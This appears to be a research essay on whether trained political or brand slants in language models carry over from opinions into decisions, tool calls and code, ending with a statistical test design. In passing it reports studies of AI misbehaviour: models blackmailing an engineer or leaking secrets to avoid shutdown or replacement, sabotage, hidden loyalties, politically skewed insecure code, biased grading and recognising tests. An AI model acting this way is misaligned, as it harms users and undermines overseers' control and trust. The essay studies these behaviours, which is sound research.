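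To test whether the slant carried over to free text, Jo asked the base model and the copy trained on mixed topics eight open questions, including one about the death penalty and one about universal healthcare. Jo read 100 replies to each and found no discernible difference between the two models. Jo suggests this is because the training adjusted only the probabilities of answer letters. The same training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all of the subjects shown. The training therefore affected unrelated subjects, but apparently only when the model had to choose a letter.

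This is weak evidence about slanted training. Jo trained the model to match the whole public, so there was no particular slant to look for in its essays. Reading replies by eye could also easily miss a moderate change, and the model is very small.

Stronger evidence comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), whose experiment includes all three grades of test. The researchers used two-option questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail. The questions cover six cultural values, one of which runs from individualism to collectivism. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of the scale. They held out every question about work and family, along with a third of the questions from the other domains.

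GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions. The effect was about as strong for work and family as for domains that appeared in training. Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and had the models respond in their own words. These replies, rated by an LLM judge, moved towards the trained side too.

Several differences could explain why free text changed here but not in Jo's experiment. Dierking and colleagues trained their models towards one side and used larger models. They also trained Llama and Gemma to produce the full sentence describing the chosen action. Unlike the letter B, that sentence contains a position that can reappear in an essay.

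Work and family were less new to these models than policing would be to the free-market model. Each value appears in the questions for every domain, and choosing individual over group goals at work is much the same decision as choosing them at school. The experiment shows that a trained value can carry over to new settings, but it doesn't test whether training on one value changes another. Dierking and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

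The change reached the two formats at different speeds. As training continued, the models became less able to choose the opposing side's multiple-choice answer, even when the prompt told them to. Some copies that had lost this ability could still argue for the opposing side in their own words, although that ability declined later too. Often the models could no longer identify which of the two options expressed the opposing value. After brief training on identification questions, Llama could again follow instructions on over 90% of held-out questions, and it mostly kept its trained leaning. A tester who saw only the multiple-choice answers could have mistaken this confusion about the options for a firm commitment.

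Changing the language is a milder change of format. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that training two models towards left-wing or right-wing positions moved their answers on most policy issues in the intended direction across five languages. A habit tied to particular English phrases therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Topics the model already knew

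A topic held out of fine-tuning still appears in the model's pretraining data. Conservative opinions on different topics tend to occur together in that data, so training that makes conservative answers about taxes more probable may do the same for conservative answers about policing. The slant would then spread along existing party lines without the model applying a general principle to new cases.

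Some direct evidence suggests that political topics are already linked inside a model before anyone slants it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using material from the US Congress labelled by party. A single direction in that activity ranked a random Republican text above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing this direction while the model was writing shifted its output systematically. Fine-tuning on partisan answers about one topic could plausibly act on the same direction, and so change the answers on every topic connected to it.

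Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of a model on left-wing or right-wing answers and picked out the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. They classed neurons that stood out for all six training topics as general and the rest as topic-specific. Transferring the activity of the general neurons from a right-trained copy into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, while transferring that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic in question.

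Next, they froze the general neurons during fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average error score for unwanted spread to other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as about 20%, which matches the fall in percentage points, but the score fell by about a third of its original value. The general neurons therefore seem to account for part of the spread, though most of it remained after they were frozen. Fine-tuning may have produced the rest by changing other parts of the model, or the method may have missed some of the relevant neurons. The test prompts also asked for an answer with a political leaning, and the judge could label it only left or right, so the results may exaggerate how partisan the models would be in ordinary use.

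Törnberg and colleagues selected the test questions on which the parties disagree most and defined direction by party support, so their experiment can't show whether a model learned a general principle or learned which answers go with each party. A model that applied free-market principles consistently would get no credit on a question where Democrats and Republicans give the same answers.

Topics on which free-market principles conflict with party positions would be more informative. A consistent free-market economist opposes tariffs and may well favour more labour migration, while the Republican Party has recently supported tariffs and tighter limits on immigration. If testers keep both topics out of the free-market model's training data, a model that has learned a free-market principle should oppose tariffs more strongly than its matched control and be more favourable to labour migration.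 If it has learned to answer like a Republican, both differences should be reversed. No change on either topic would suggest a narrower habit, tied to the topics in its training data.

Opposition to tariffs wouldn't fully settle the question, because libertarian economists hold the same combination of views and the model has read them too. An invented dispute, such as how a fictional harbour should allocate its moorings, would reduce this problem because no party has a position on it. Testers could also train a copy of the model on conservative answers about taxes and liberal answers about guns. If a single left-right disposition produces the slant, the two kinds of training should largely cancel out on any held-out topic. If associations between related topics produce it, the copy should lean conservative on welfare, which is related to taxes, and liberal on policing, which is related to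 guns.

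## Whether a trained slant reaches advice, tool use and code

Testing whether a trained slant affects a model's decisions requires changing a disposition through training and then measuring something other than the model's stated opinions.

Few experiments appear to have trained a preference for a political outlook, a brand or a country into a model and then tested its effect on hiring, purchases, tool calls or code. Terry measured opinions, as did Törnberg and colleagues. Graham and colleagues went only slightly further, measuring replies to users who had dangerous plans. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes both parts of such a test, but in separate settings. One scores the political lean of fine-tuned models from the views they express. Another counts how often models recommend a female-dominated occupation to someone with a woman's name or a male-dominated one to someone with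 a man's. Giving the job test to the politically fine-tuned models would test transfer directly.

Published test models with secret loyalties also don't show whether a trained preference carries over from stated opinions into decisions, because their builders specified the behaviour in advance. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce a model that chooses when and how to act on its loyalty. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related cases, such as safety training.

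### Safety training in chat and behaviour with tools

Developers use mostly conversations to train assistants to avoid harm, and then need to know how those assistants act when using tools. Safety training is therefore a useful stand-in for an implanted preference.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of the safety data Anthropic used to train those models was ordinary conversations without tools. The researchers report that this kind of data had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but wasn't enough for models used as agents.

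Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether another part of training had accidentally encouraged the harmful behaviour. If so, the models' behaviour should have worsened during the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it continued to improve. They concluded that the safety training had left a gap.

Adding more conversations closed the gap, which suggests that conversations can affect tool use. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after further training of Claude Sonnet 4.

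| Further training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more discussion of the assistant's ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

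In the advice conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helped them think it through. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations reduced harmful actions as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests. But the conversations had almost no effect unless Claude first rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

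Two sets of conversations about the same sort of dilemma can therefore have very different effects on a model's actions. Kutasov and colleagues think the better answers worked because they taught the reasons for behaving well. If that's right, 200 answers that explain why markets work might affect the free-market model's shortlist more than 200 that merely endorse markets. A null result with one training set wouldn't rule out transfer from another.

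The disposition also seems to depend on whether a situation resembles the training. Adding tool descriptions to the conversational tasks used in reinforcement learning substantially reduced harmful actions, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A foundation that gave the free-market model a new name and a page of scoring instructions could presumably weaken the model's slant in the same way.

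Giving advice is already a decision, so these results show transfer from recommendations to tool use. They leave open whether training on opinions alone would have the same effect. The training and the tests also both concerned breaking rules to reach a goal, so they had more in common than an essay on capital taxation has with a shortlist of housing projects.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how five openly available models handled harmful requests in chat and with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The study didn't vary the models' training. Its tool-use prompts also named particular tools, so part of the difference between chat and tool use may come from the wording.

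### Documents, cheese and ovens

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to make conversational training carry over more reliably. They first trained models on documents that discussed how the model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on single-exchange conversations. In the test, the model ran a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information.

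The combined training cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B's rate also came close to zero, so for that model the documents may mainly have reduced the number of examples needed.

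The same work comes closest to testing an implanted preference. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

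The two copies are good controls for each other because only the documents differed. But the tests measured preferences and political opinions, while the email scenario used different models with different training. Giving the two cheese models a shopping budget and a checkout tool would test whether their trained preferences affect what they buy.

Training a model on documents that teach a fact can change what the model does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted invented facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The model generally used these facts in later tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless they were egregiously false. The documents about factory farming in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* had no such effect on later tasks, perhaps because few tasks require an opinion about farming in the way that oven code requires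 a temperature.

### Actions in dilemmas and recommendations of brands

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained many copies of four models, each on a single value from Anthropic's constitution. They then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions, and an LLM judge scored how well the model's action fitted a given value. If a is the base model's average score for that value and a′ is the trained copy's, the effect of training is

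- G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same
- G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If a copy's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, it has moved half the distance to a perfect score of 1, so G is 0.5. If its score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, it has moved three quarters of the distance to 0, so G is −0.75.

Training on a value consistently moved a model's actions towards that value. This is some of the clearest evidence that training a disposition can change choices as well as opinions. However, the choices were in written scenarios and had no consequences.

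The training also changed how well the models' actions fitted other values, and the values' descriptions were almost useless for predicting which ones. Similarity between two descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects, compared with 0.45 for the best method based on the models' internal activity. A tester who checked only decisions that sound economic could therefore miss other changes in the free-market model.

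Recommendations can shift even when the training data barely mention the things recommended. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand they recommended differed from the one they named.

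To find out where these picks came from, Parikh compared versions of three open models saved after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example answers mostly left the picks unchanged. The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. After this stage, the models' probability of picking the recommended brand over the better-known one rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. Yet in one set of 260,000 pairs, the better answer to a relevant request named the recommended brand only three times.

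The timing is less certain for OLMo 3 7B, the model with the largest increase. Parikh calculated these figures from the probabilities the model assigned to each brand, but when the model wrote out its answers, its picks changed at a later stage.

Parikh suspects that the preference came from the language models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o was the only judge for one of the three models, and that model's picks moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Training another copy of that model on the same answers, rated by a different judge, would test this explanation.

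The experiment can't show that stated opinions transfer to recommendations, because nobody tried to train in a preference for Brooks, and naming Nike isn't an opinion about Nike. Testers still have reason to be cautious about training data, because searching it for brand names would have given almost no warning of the change.

### Partisan text and later classifiers

In an older experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured both political position and later decisions. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* describes their work with RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. They trained four copies further on news or Reddit posts from the left or the right. They placed each copy on the Political Compass by having it complete a sentence about whether it agreed with each proposition. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved the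 social score from 2.97 to −3.03, although most shifts were small.

Feng and colleagues then trained every copy on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The copies differed only in the partisan text they had been trained on, so they serve as controls for one another. Their overall accuracy on hate speech was nearly identical. On misinformation, the copies trained on right-leaning text scored 86.5% and 86.0%, and those trained on left-leaning text scored 88.6% and 87.8%.

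Larger differences could appear when Feng and colleagues separated the hate speech by its target, as in these four cases.

| Target | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

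The copies trained on left-leaning text were better than the right-leaning copies at detecting hate speech against Black or LGBTQ+ people, and slightly worse at detecting it against white people. A general loss of skill from right-leaning text can't explain that reversal. Feng and colleagues also describe the right-leaning copies as better at detecting hate speech against men, but the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest of all on that task.

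Most of these differences are only one or two points, but they remained after every copy was trained on the same tens of thousands of labelled examples. A foundation that fine-tuned the free-market model on its own past decisions might also fail to remove all of the slant.

But partisan text changes a model's knowledge as well as its political position. A copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts learns from different insults, in different contexts, than one trained on left-leaning posts. That difference could cause its errors even if its political position had no influence. The experiment shows that politically slanted training can affect later decisions, but not how much the models' political position contributed.

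### From choices to self-description

Training can also start with a model's choices and then test its words. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. A character called Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute i a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always took the condo with the higher total

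U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is the condo's score on attribute i. The model saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

When choosing between new options, the fine-tuned model closely followed the intended attribute weights, with a correlation of 0.84 between those and the weights it used. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o. Because the intended weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from what people usually want in a condo.

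Plunkett and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Betley and others. They write that models trained on risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour in that experiment could report the tendency. Similarly, when Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

None of this establishes that training on opinions changes choices. Suppose the model's choices and its descriptions of itself both depend on the same internal rule. Training on choices changes the rule, so the descriptions change too. But training on descriptions could change only what the model says about itself and leave the rule, and therefore the choices, as they were.

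Alternatively, choices and descriptions could both depend on a shared disposition that either kind of training would change. Plunkett and colleagues' result is about equally likely under both explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer one. The two explanations make different predictions about the free-market model, which was trained only on written answers.

Choices also contain information that opinions lack. We can estimate fairly well from fifty of Macbeth's decisions how much ceiling height he would give up for more floor area. But we can't tell from an essay in favour of markets how much weaker a voucher project can be than a public housing project and still make the shortlist. Even if the essay changed the model's general disposition, something else would have to determine how much its decisions changed.

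The prompts in this experiment also made it easy for the model to connect its choices with its answers about weights, because both sets of prompts told it to imagine being Macbeth shopping for a condo. Nothing in the free-market model's training connects an answer about tariffs with a scoring sheet for housing projects.

Asking a model to describe its own preferences could still help a tester who suspects that someone trained a preference directly into its decisions. It takes little effort, and the answer may be partly accurate. But it's far from reliable, since direct questions never exposed the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger had trained into their models.

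### Insecure code and political triggers

The best-known claim about politics and code concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike tested the model on 50 programming tasks. In the instructions, CrowdStrike specified the kind of organisation the code was for and sometimes where it was based. Neither detail should affect how secure the code is.

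DeepSeek-R1's programs had vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the instructions included no such details. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports 16% for a Western open-source model. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute difference is about 8 percentage points.

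That comparison is weaker than it sounds. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details and generated 250 programs for each, from five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If both percentages come from samples of that size, they represent about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs, and a simple two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce three or four differences that large.

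The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. The scoring also seems reasonable. An LLM judge rated the programs, and a human check of 85 of them found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to identify the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese law taught it to associate certain groups with something negative, and that this association affected its code. If so, training on what the model may say about a group would also have changed how safely it writes software for that group, which is an especially troubling kind of transfer.

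Other explanations fit the same figures. The association could come from the model's original training text, without any political training by DeepSeek. Code quality might also fall when a request comes close to triggering a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and its written reasoning sometimes discussed whether helping such a group would break the rules. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need a copy of DeepSeek-R1 trained the same way but without the political material.

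DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B is a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's responses. CrowdStrike reports that it often showed even stronger biases than DeepSeek-R1. If the original Llama doesn't write worse code for the same groups, the smaller model must have learned the bias by imitating DeepSeek-R1. That result would show that the bias can spread through a model's responses, but not how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it.

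### Filters outside the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block or cut off replies, and a tester may mistake this for a trained slant. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a likely case in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran several agents for two weeks with email, file access and a chat server. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model made and hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

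A researcher asked Quinn, an agent running on a Moonshot model, about the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research into subjects that DeepSeek's models avoid. Quinn's replies repeatedly stopped partway through with "An unknown error occurred". Someone recording only which tasks the agent finished would have seen it fail on requests about Chinese politics, as if Moonshot had trained the model to avoid them.

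The text before the interruptions doesn't look like avoidance. Quinn's notes on Lai described his newspaper as pro-democracy and forced to close, and listed the governments and international bodies that had condemned the sentence. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to Moonshot's service. One reply was more ambiguous. Just before the error, it switched to a Chinese sentence declining to answer, which could have come from the model or a filter.

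Kimi K2.5's weights are publicly available, so a tester could run the same prompts without Moonshot's service and see whether the replies finish. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals it recorded. In some cases, the model planned the whole program before declining to write it.

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, as many commercial models do, testers can at least count errors separately from refusals and run both copies of the model through the same service. A filter that blocks every grant application mentioning Hong Kong would then affect the free-market model and its control equally. The comparison could still be misleading if one copy used more of the phrases that trigger the filter.

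### When a model lacks the skill

Small models take little compute to fine-tune, but they often fail at tasks with several steps, and failure can hide a slant. Suppose the free-market model favours voucher projects by 30 percentage points whenever it completes a shortlist. If it completes only one in five, and otherwise picks applications at random, the measured effect is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. A few dozen runs would probably be too few to detect it.

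In safety tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B made the fewest unsafe tool calls of the five models under ordinary prompts, but much of this apparent safety came from calling tools less often. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Skill may also account for some of the differences between formats. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that four widely used models showed very different values when the same items appeared as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. An agent that loses track of a task halfway through can produce a result that looks like a different priority.

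Recording the tool calls a model attempts, including those that fail, would recover some of the lost information. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, failed tool calls and actual effects. If the free-market model attempts a call to shortlist a voucher project but gets the format wrong, the failed call shows a leaning that the finished shortlist doesn't.

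Fine-tuning can damage a model's skills, as it did in Jo's experiment. Training a small model on two hundred academic essays might make it worse at using tools, whatever the essays' politics. The matched control should lose about as much skill, so the damage would mainly make a real slant harder to detect.

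## What a test that could settle the question would look like

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that trained a preference and measured opinions, or measured decisions without training the preference. An experiment on the free-market model could train the preference and measure both opinions and decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is a good guide to the measurement. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on subtly harmful medical advice and tested how much their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. All figures for the free-market model below are invented.

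### Training the copies

The testers start with one base model and the 200 economics questions from Graham and colleagues' dataset, each with a right-slanted, a left-slanted and a balanced answer. Every copy of the model gets the same questions and the same amount of training. They train each version several times, changing only the seed, a number that fixes random choices in training such as the order of the examples.

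The balanced copies are the matched control. If the slant affects decisions, the decisions of the right-slanted and left-slanted copies should differ from the control's in opposite directions. If both differ in the same direction, as those of Terry's sports-team copies mostly did, the political slant of the answers probably isn't the cause.

It would also help to train some copies on data in which only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the economics answers are right-slanted. Kaplan varied the mix in a similar way, replacing between 1% and 99% of the correct medical answers with harmful answers to the same questions while keeping the training set at 6,000 examples. If the shift in decisions grew with the slanted share, it would be harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

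### Measuring opinions and decisions

Each copy gives its opinions in conversations separate from those in which it makes decisions, so that an answer about markets can't influence a later shortlist. It answers agree-or-disagree questions, which are given in several wordings and with the options in both orders. It also writes short essays, which a panel of judges labels as for free markets, against them or neutral. The questions cover both trained and held-out topics. The two measures are the percentage of answers that agree with a free-market proposition and the percentage of essays that favour free markets.

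For the main decision, each copy works as an agent for the housing foundation. It opens a folder of ten applications, reads the scoring sheet and writes the best five to a file. Four applications are clearly strong and four are weak, so the other two, A and B, compete for the fifth spot. In half the runs, A proposes rent vouchers and B proposes public housing. In the other half, the testers swap the two policies but keep the budgets, the applicants' records and the number of families housed the same. A copy that prefers A because it is better written will pick vouchers in one half and public housing in the other, so that preference cancels out. The score is the share of runs in which the voucher project gets the fifth spot. The testers need to count separately the runs in which the agent picks both, picks neither or fails to finish.

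Betley and colleagues used similar false labels with coding agents. They gave the agents a spreadsheet of answers to grade, all written by one model but attributed to different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The wording of the foundation's scoring sheet could also affect bias, so the testers should run the shortlist with and without a line asking for impartial scoring.

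Applications A and B have to be close in quality, or no slant could change the result. The testers can run a pilot on the balanced copies, keep the pairs in which each application wins at least 30% of the time, and discard the pilot runs. If they also use a pilot to find the tasks where the slant looks strongest, they need new scenarios for the real measurement. Kaplan's preliminary run found a shift of about 18 points on one set of questions, but only 12 points on new questions about the same subject.

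The advice task is the council officer's question about bus routes. The testers write figures that show a private tender and a council-run service performing equally well, swap the figures between the two options, and count how often the model recommends each.

The coding task is the parking-permit program. According to the request, the council has used both auctions and waiting lists and would accept either. The testers run each finished program on the same list of invented drivers, each with a bid and an application date. If the permits go to the highest bidders, the testers can classify the program as an auction without needing a judge.

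### The transfer ratio

A natural way to summarise the results is

transfer ratio = shift in decisions ÷ shift in opinions

with both shifts in percentage points and measured against the balanced copies. Suppose the right-slanted copies agree with free-market propositions in 80% of runs and the balanced copies in 50%, a shift of 30 points. The voucher project gets the last place in 56% of the right-slanted copies' runs and 50% of the balanced copies', a shift of 6 points. The transfer ratio is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2.

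The two scales have no common unit, so we can't conclude that a fifth of the preference reached the decisions. The Thurstonian bias of 0.5 from the earlier example moves the choice by 19 points when the two projects are equally good, but by only 4 when the voucher project is clearly worse. With an opinion shift of 30 points, the ratio of the choice shift to the opinion shift would be 0.64 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, even though the model and its bias are the same and only the applications differ.

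One remedy is to train another copy directly on shortlisting decisions that favour vouchers. If that copy's shortlisting shifts towards vouchers by 40 points, and the shortlisting of the copies trained on opinions shifts by 6, training on opinions had 15% of the effect of training on the decision itself. Both figures come from the same task, but the comparison still depends on how strongly the testers trained the extra copy.

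The ratio is also unreliable when opinions barely move. If decisions shift by 6 points and opinions by 2, the ratio is 3. If the true shift in opinions is only half a point, the ratio is 12, and if opinions moved slightly the other way, it is negative. A model that declines to give political opinions but still favours vouchers in its decisions would have no meaningful ratio. The testers should therefore report the two shifts first, and calculate the ratio only if the opinion shift is clearly different from zero.

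Even then, the ratio needs a confidence interval. If each shift in the example has a standard error of 2 points, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.33. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from measuring the shift in decisions.

### How many runs

Suppose the balanced copy picks the voucher project 50% of the time, and the testers want to detect a rise to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The rise then has to be 2.8 times its standard error, which is 1.96 for the two-sided test plus 0.84 for the 80%. A yes-or-no choice near 50% has a variance of about 0.25, so each model needs

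n = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 independent runs.

Ten runs on the same scenario aren't independent, because some housing problems suit vouchers better than others. If the correlation between runs on the same scenario is 0.2, the testers must multiply the number of runs by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The test would need about 4,390 runs per model, spread over some 440 scenarios. Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same scenario would make the result look more certain than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error that accounted for such correlation was three times the naive one.

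The testers can recover much of this loss by giving both models the same scenarios and comparing them one scenario at a time. If a scenario favours vouchers for both copies, the subtraction removes its effect. Miller's formula for the number of scenarios is

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

where δ is the shift to detect, K is the number of runs per scenario, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' run-to-run variances. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from scenario to scenario. It is small when the same scenarios favour vouchers for both. In the example, each σ² is 0.20 and each model's own rate varies between scenarios with a variance of 0.05. If the two models' rates have a correlation of r, then ω² = 0.10 × (1 − r).

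| Design | Scenarios | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| One run per scenario | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| Ten runs per scenario, different scenarios for each model | 440 | 4,390 |
| Ten runs, same scenarios, r = 0.5 | 280 | 2,820 |
| Ten runs, same scenarios, r = 0.8 | 190 | 1,880 |

Two copies of one base model would probably agree on most scenarios, so the last row seems the most realistic.

Kaplan used six versions of each question but counted them as a single observation, because rewording a scenario doesn't make it a new one. He applies the same reasoning to the insecure-code experiment. Its main evaluation had only eight questions, so it gave eight independent observations for one model and one change, however many replies the researchers collected.

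If each of the three decision tasks has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. To address this, the testers could name the shortlist as the main outcome in advance, or correct all three results for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies such corrections to every comparison, so researchers can't correct only the ones they choose to report.

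### Why seeds limit the conclusion

These numbers are enough to compare two particular copies, but not to show that right-slanted training changes decisions, because two copies trained on the same balanced answers might also make different decisions.

Suppose the voucher rate varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one right-slanted and one balanced copy, the difference between them has a standard error of at least 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, however many times each is run. With five copies on each side, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, but detecting a 5-point shift reliably would take about a dozen on each side. The total number of runs needn't grow, because running each scenario once on a dozen copies gives more runs per scenario than running it ten times on one copy.

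Seeds may matter less than this. Kaplan trained his main model, Qwen3.5-9B, twice on the fully harmful data, and its alignment fell by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with the other. But two runs are too few to establish how much results vary between seeds, and a political slant might be less stable than the effect of 6,000 harmful answers. A first step that takes little compute would be to train several balanced copies and measure how much they differ.

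### Reporting a null result

Suppose the voucher rate is 1 point higher in the right-slanted copies, with a standard error of 1.8. The difference isn't significant, but that alone doesn't show that the decisions stayed the same.

The testers first need positive controls. A copy told to prefer vouchers should change its shortlist, much as Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote better when urged to make an effort. But an explicit instruction is easy to follow, so the copy trained directly on shortlisting decisions is a more demanding check.

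The 90% interval for the decision shift runs from about −2.0 to 4.0 points. Dividing 4.0 by the opinion shift of 30 gives an upper bound of about 0.13 on the transfer ratio, if the uncertainty in the opinion shift is small enough to ignore.

An equivalence test can support the claim that the effect is negligible. The testers choose a margin, say 5 points either way, and run two one-sided tests of whether the true shift is below +5 and above −5. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. This result passes with a margin of 5 points but would fail with a margin of 3. If the true shift were zero, an experiment this precise would pass at 5 points about three quarters of the time.

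Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because afterwards anyone can find one that fits. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference and acknowledges that he hadn't fixed it before measuring. The margin also has to reflect how much the decisions matter, and 5 points may be far too wide for a model that thousands of organisations use.

Small biases can add up. Suppose a model favors voucher projects in 52% of close decisions instead of 50%. A foundation that makes 50 such decisions would fund one extra voucher project, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Over 10,000 decisions at many foundations, the same bias would fund 200 extra voucher projects. The bias wouldn't cancel out across foundations, as the biases of many human reviewers might, because every foundation would be using the same model. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about six times as many runs as detecting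 a 5-point one.

Repeated selection compounds a bias. If voucher projects pass each of three rounds 55% of the time and equally good public housing projects pass 45% of the time, about 1.8 voucher projects survive for every public housing project. Betley and colleagues describe the biases they found as often small, but their small size is less reassuring when the model makes the same kind of choice repeatedly.

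### Models that recognise a test

An agent might score applications more carefully because it has noticed that the foundation doesn't exist. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and ordinary ones also produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined.

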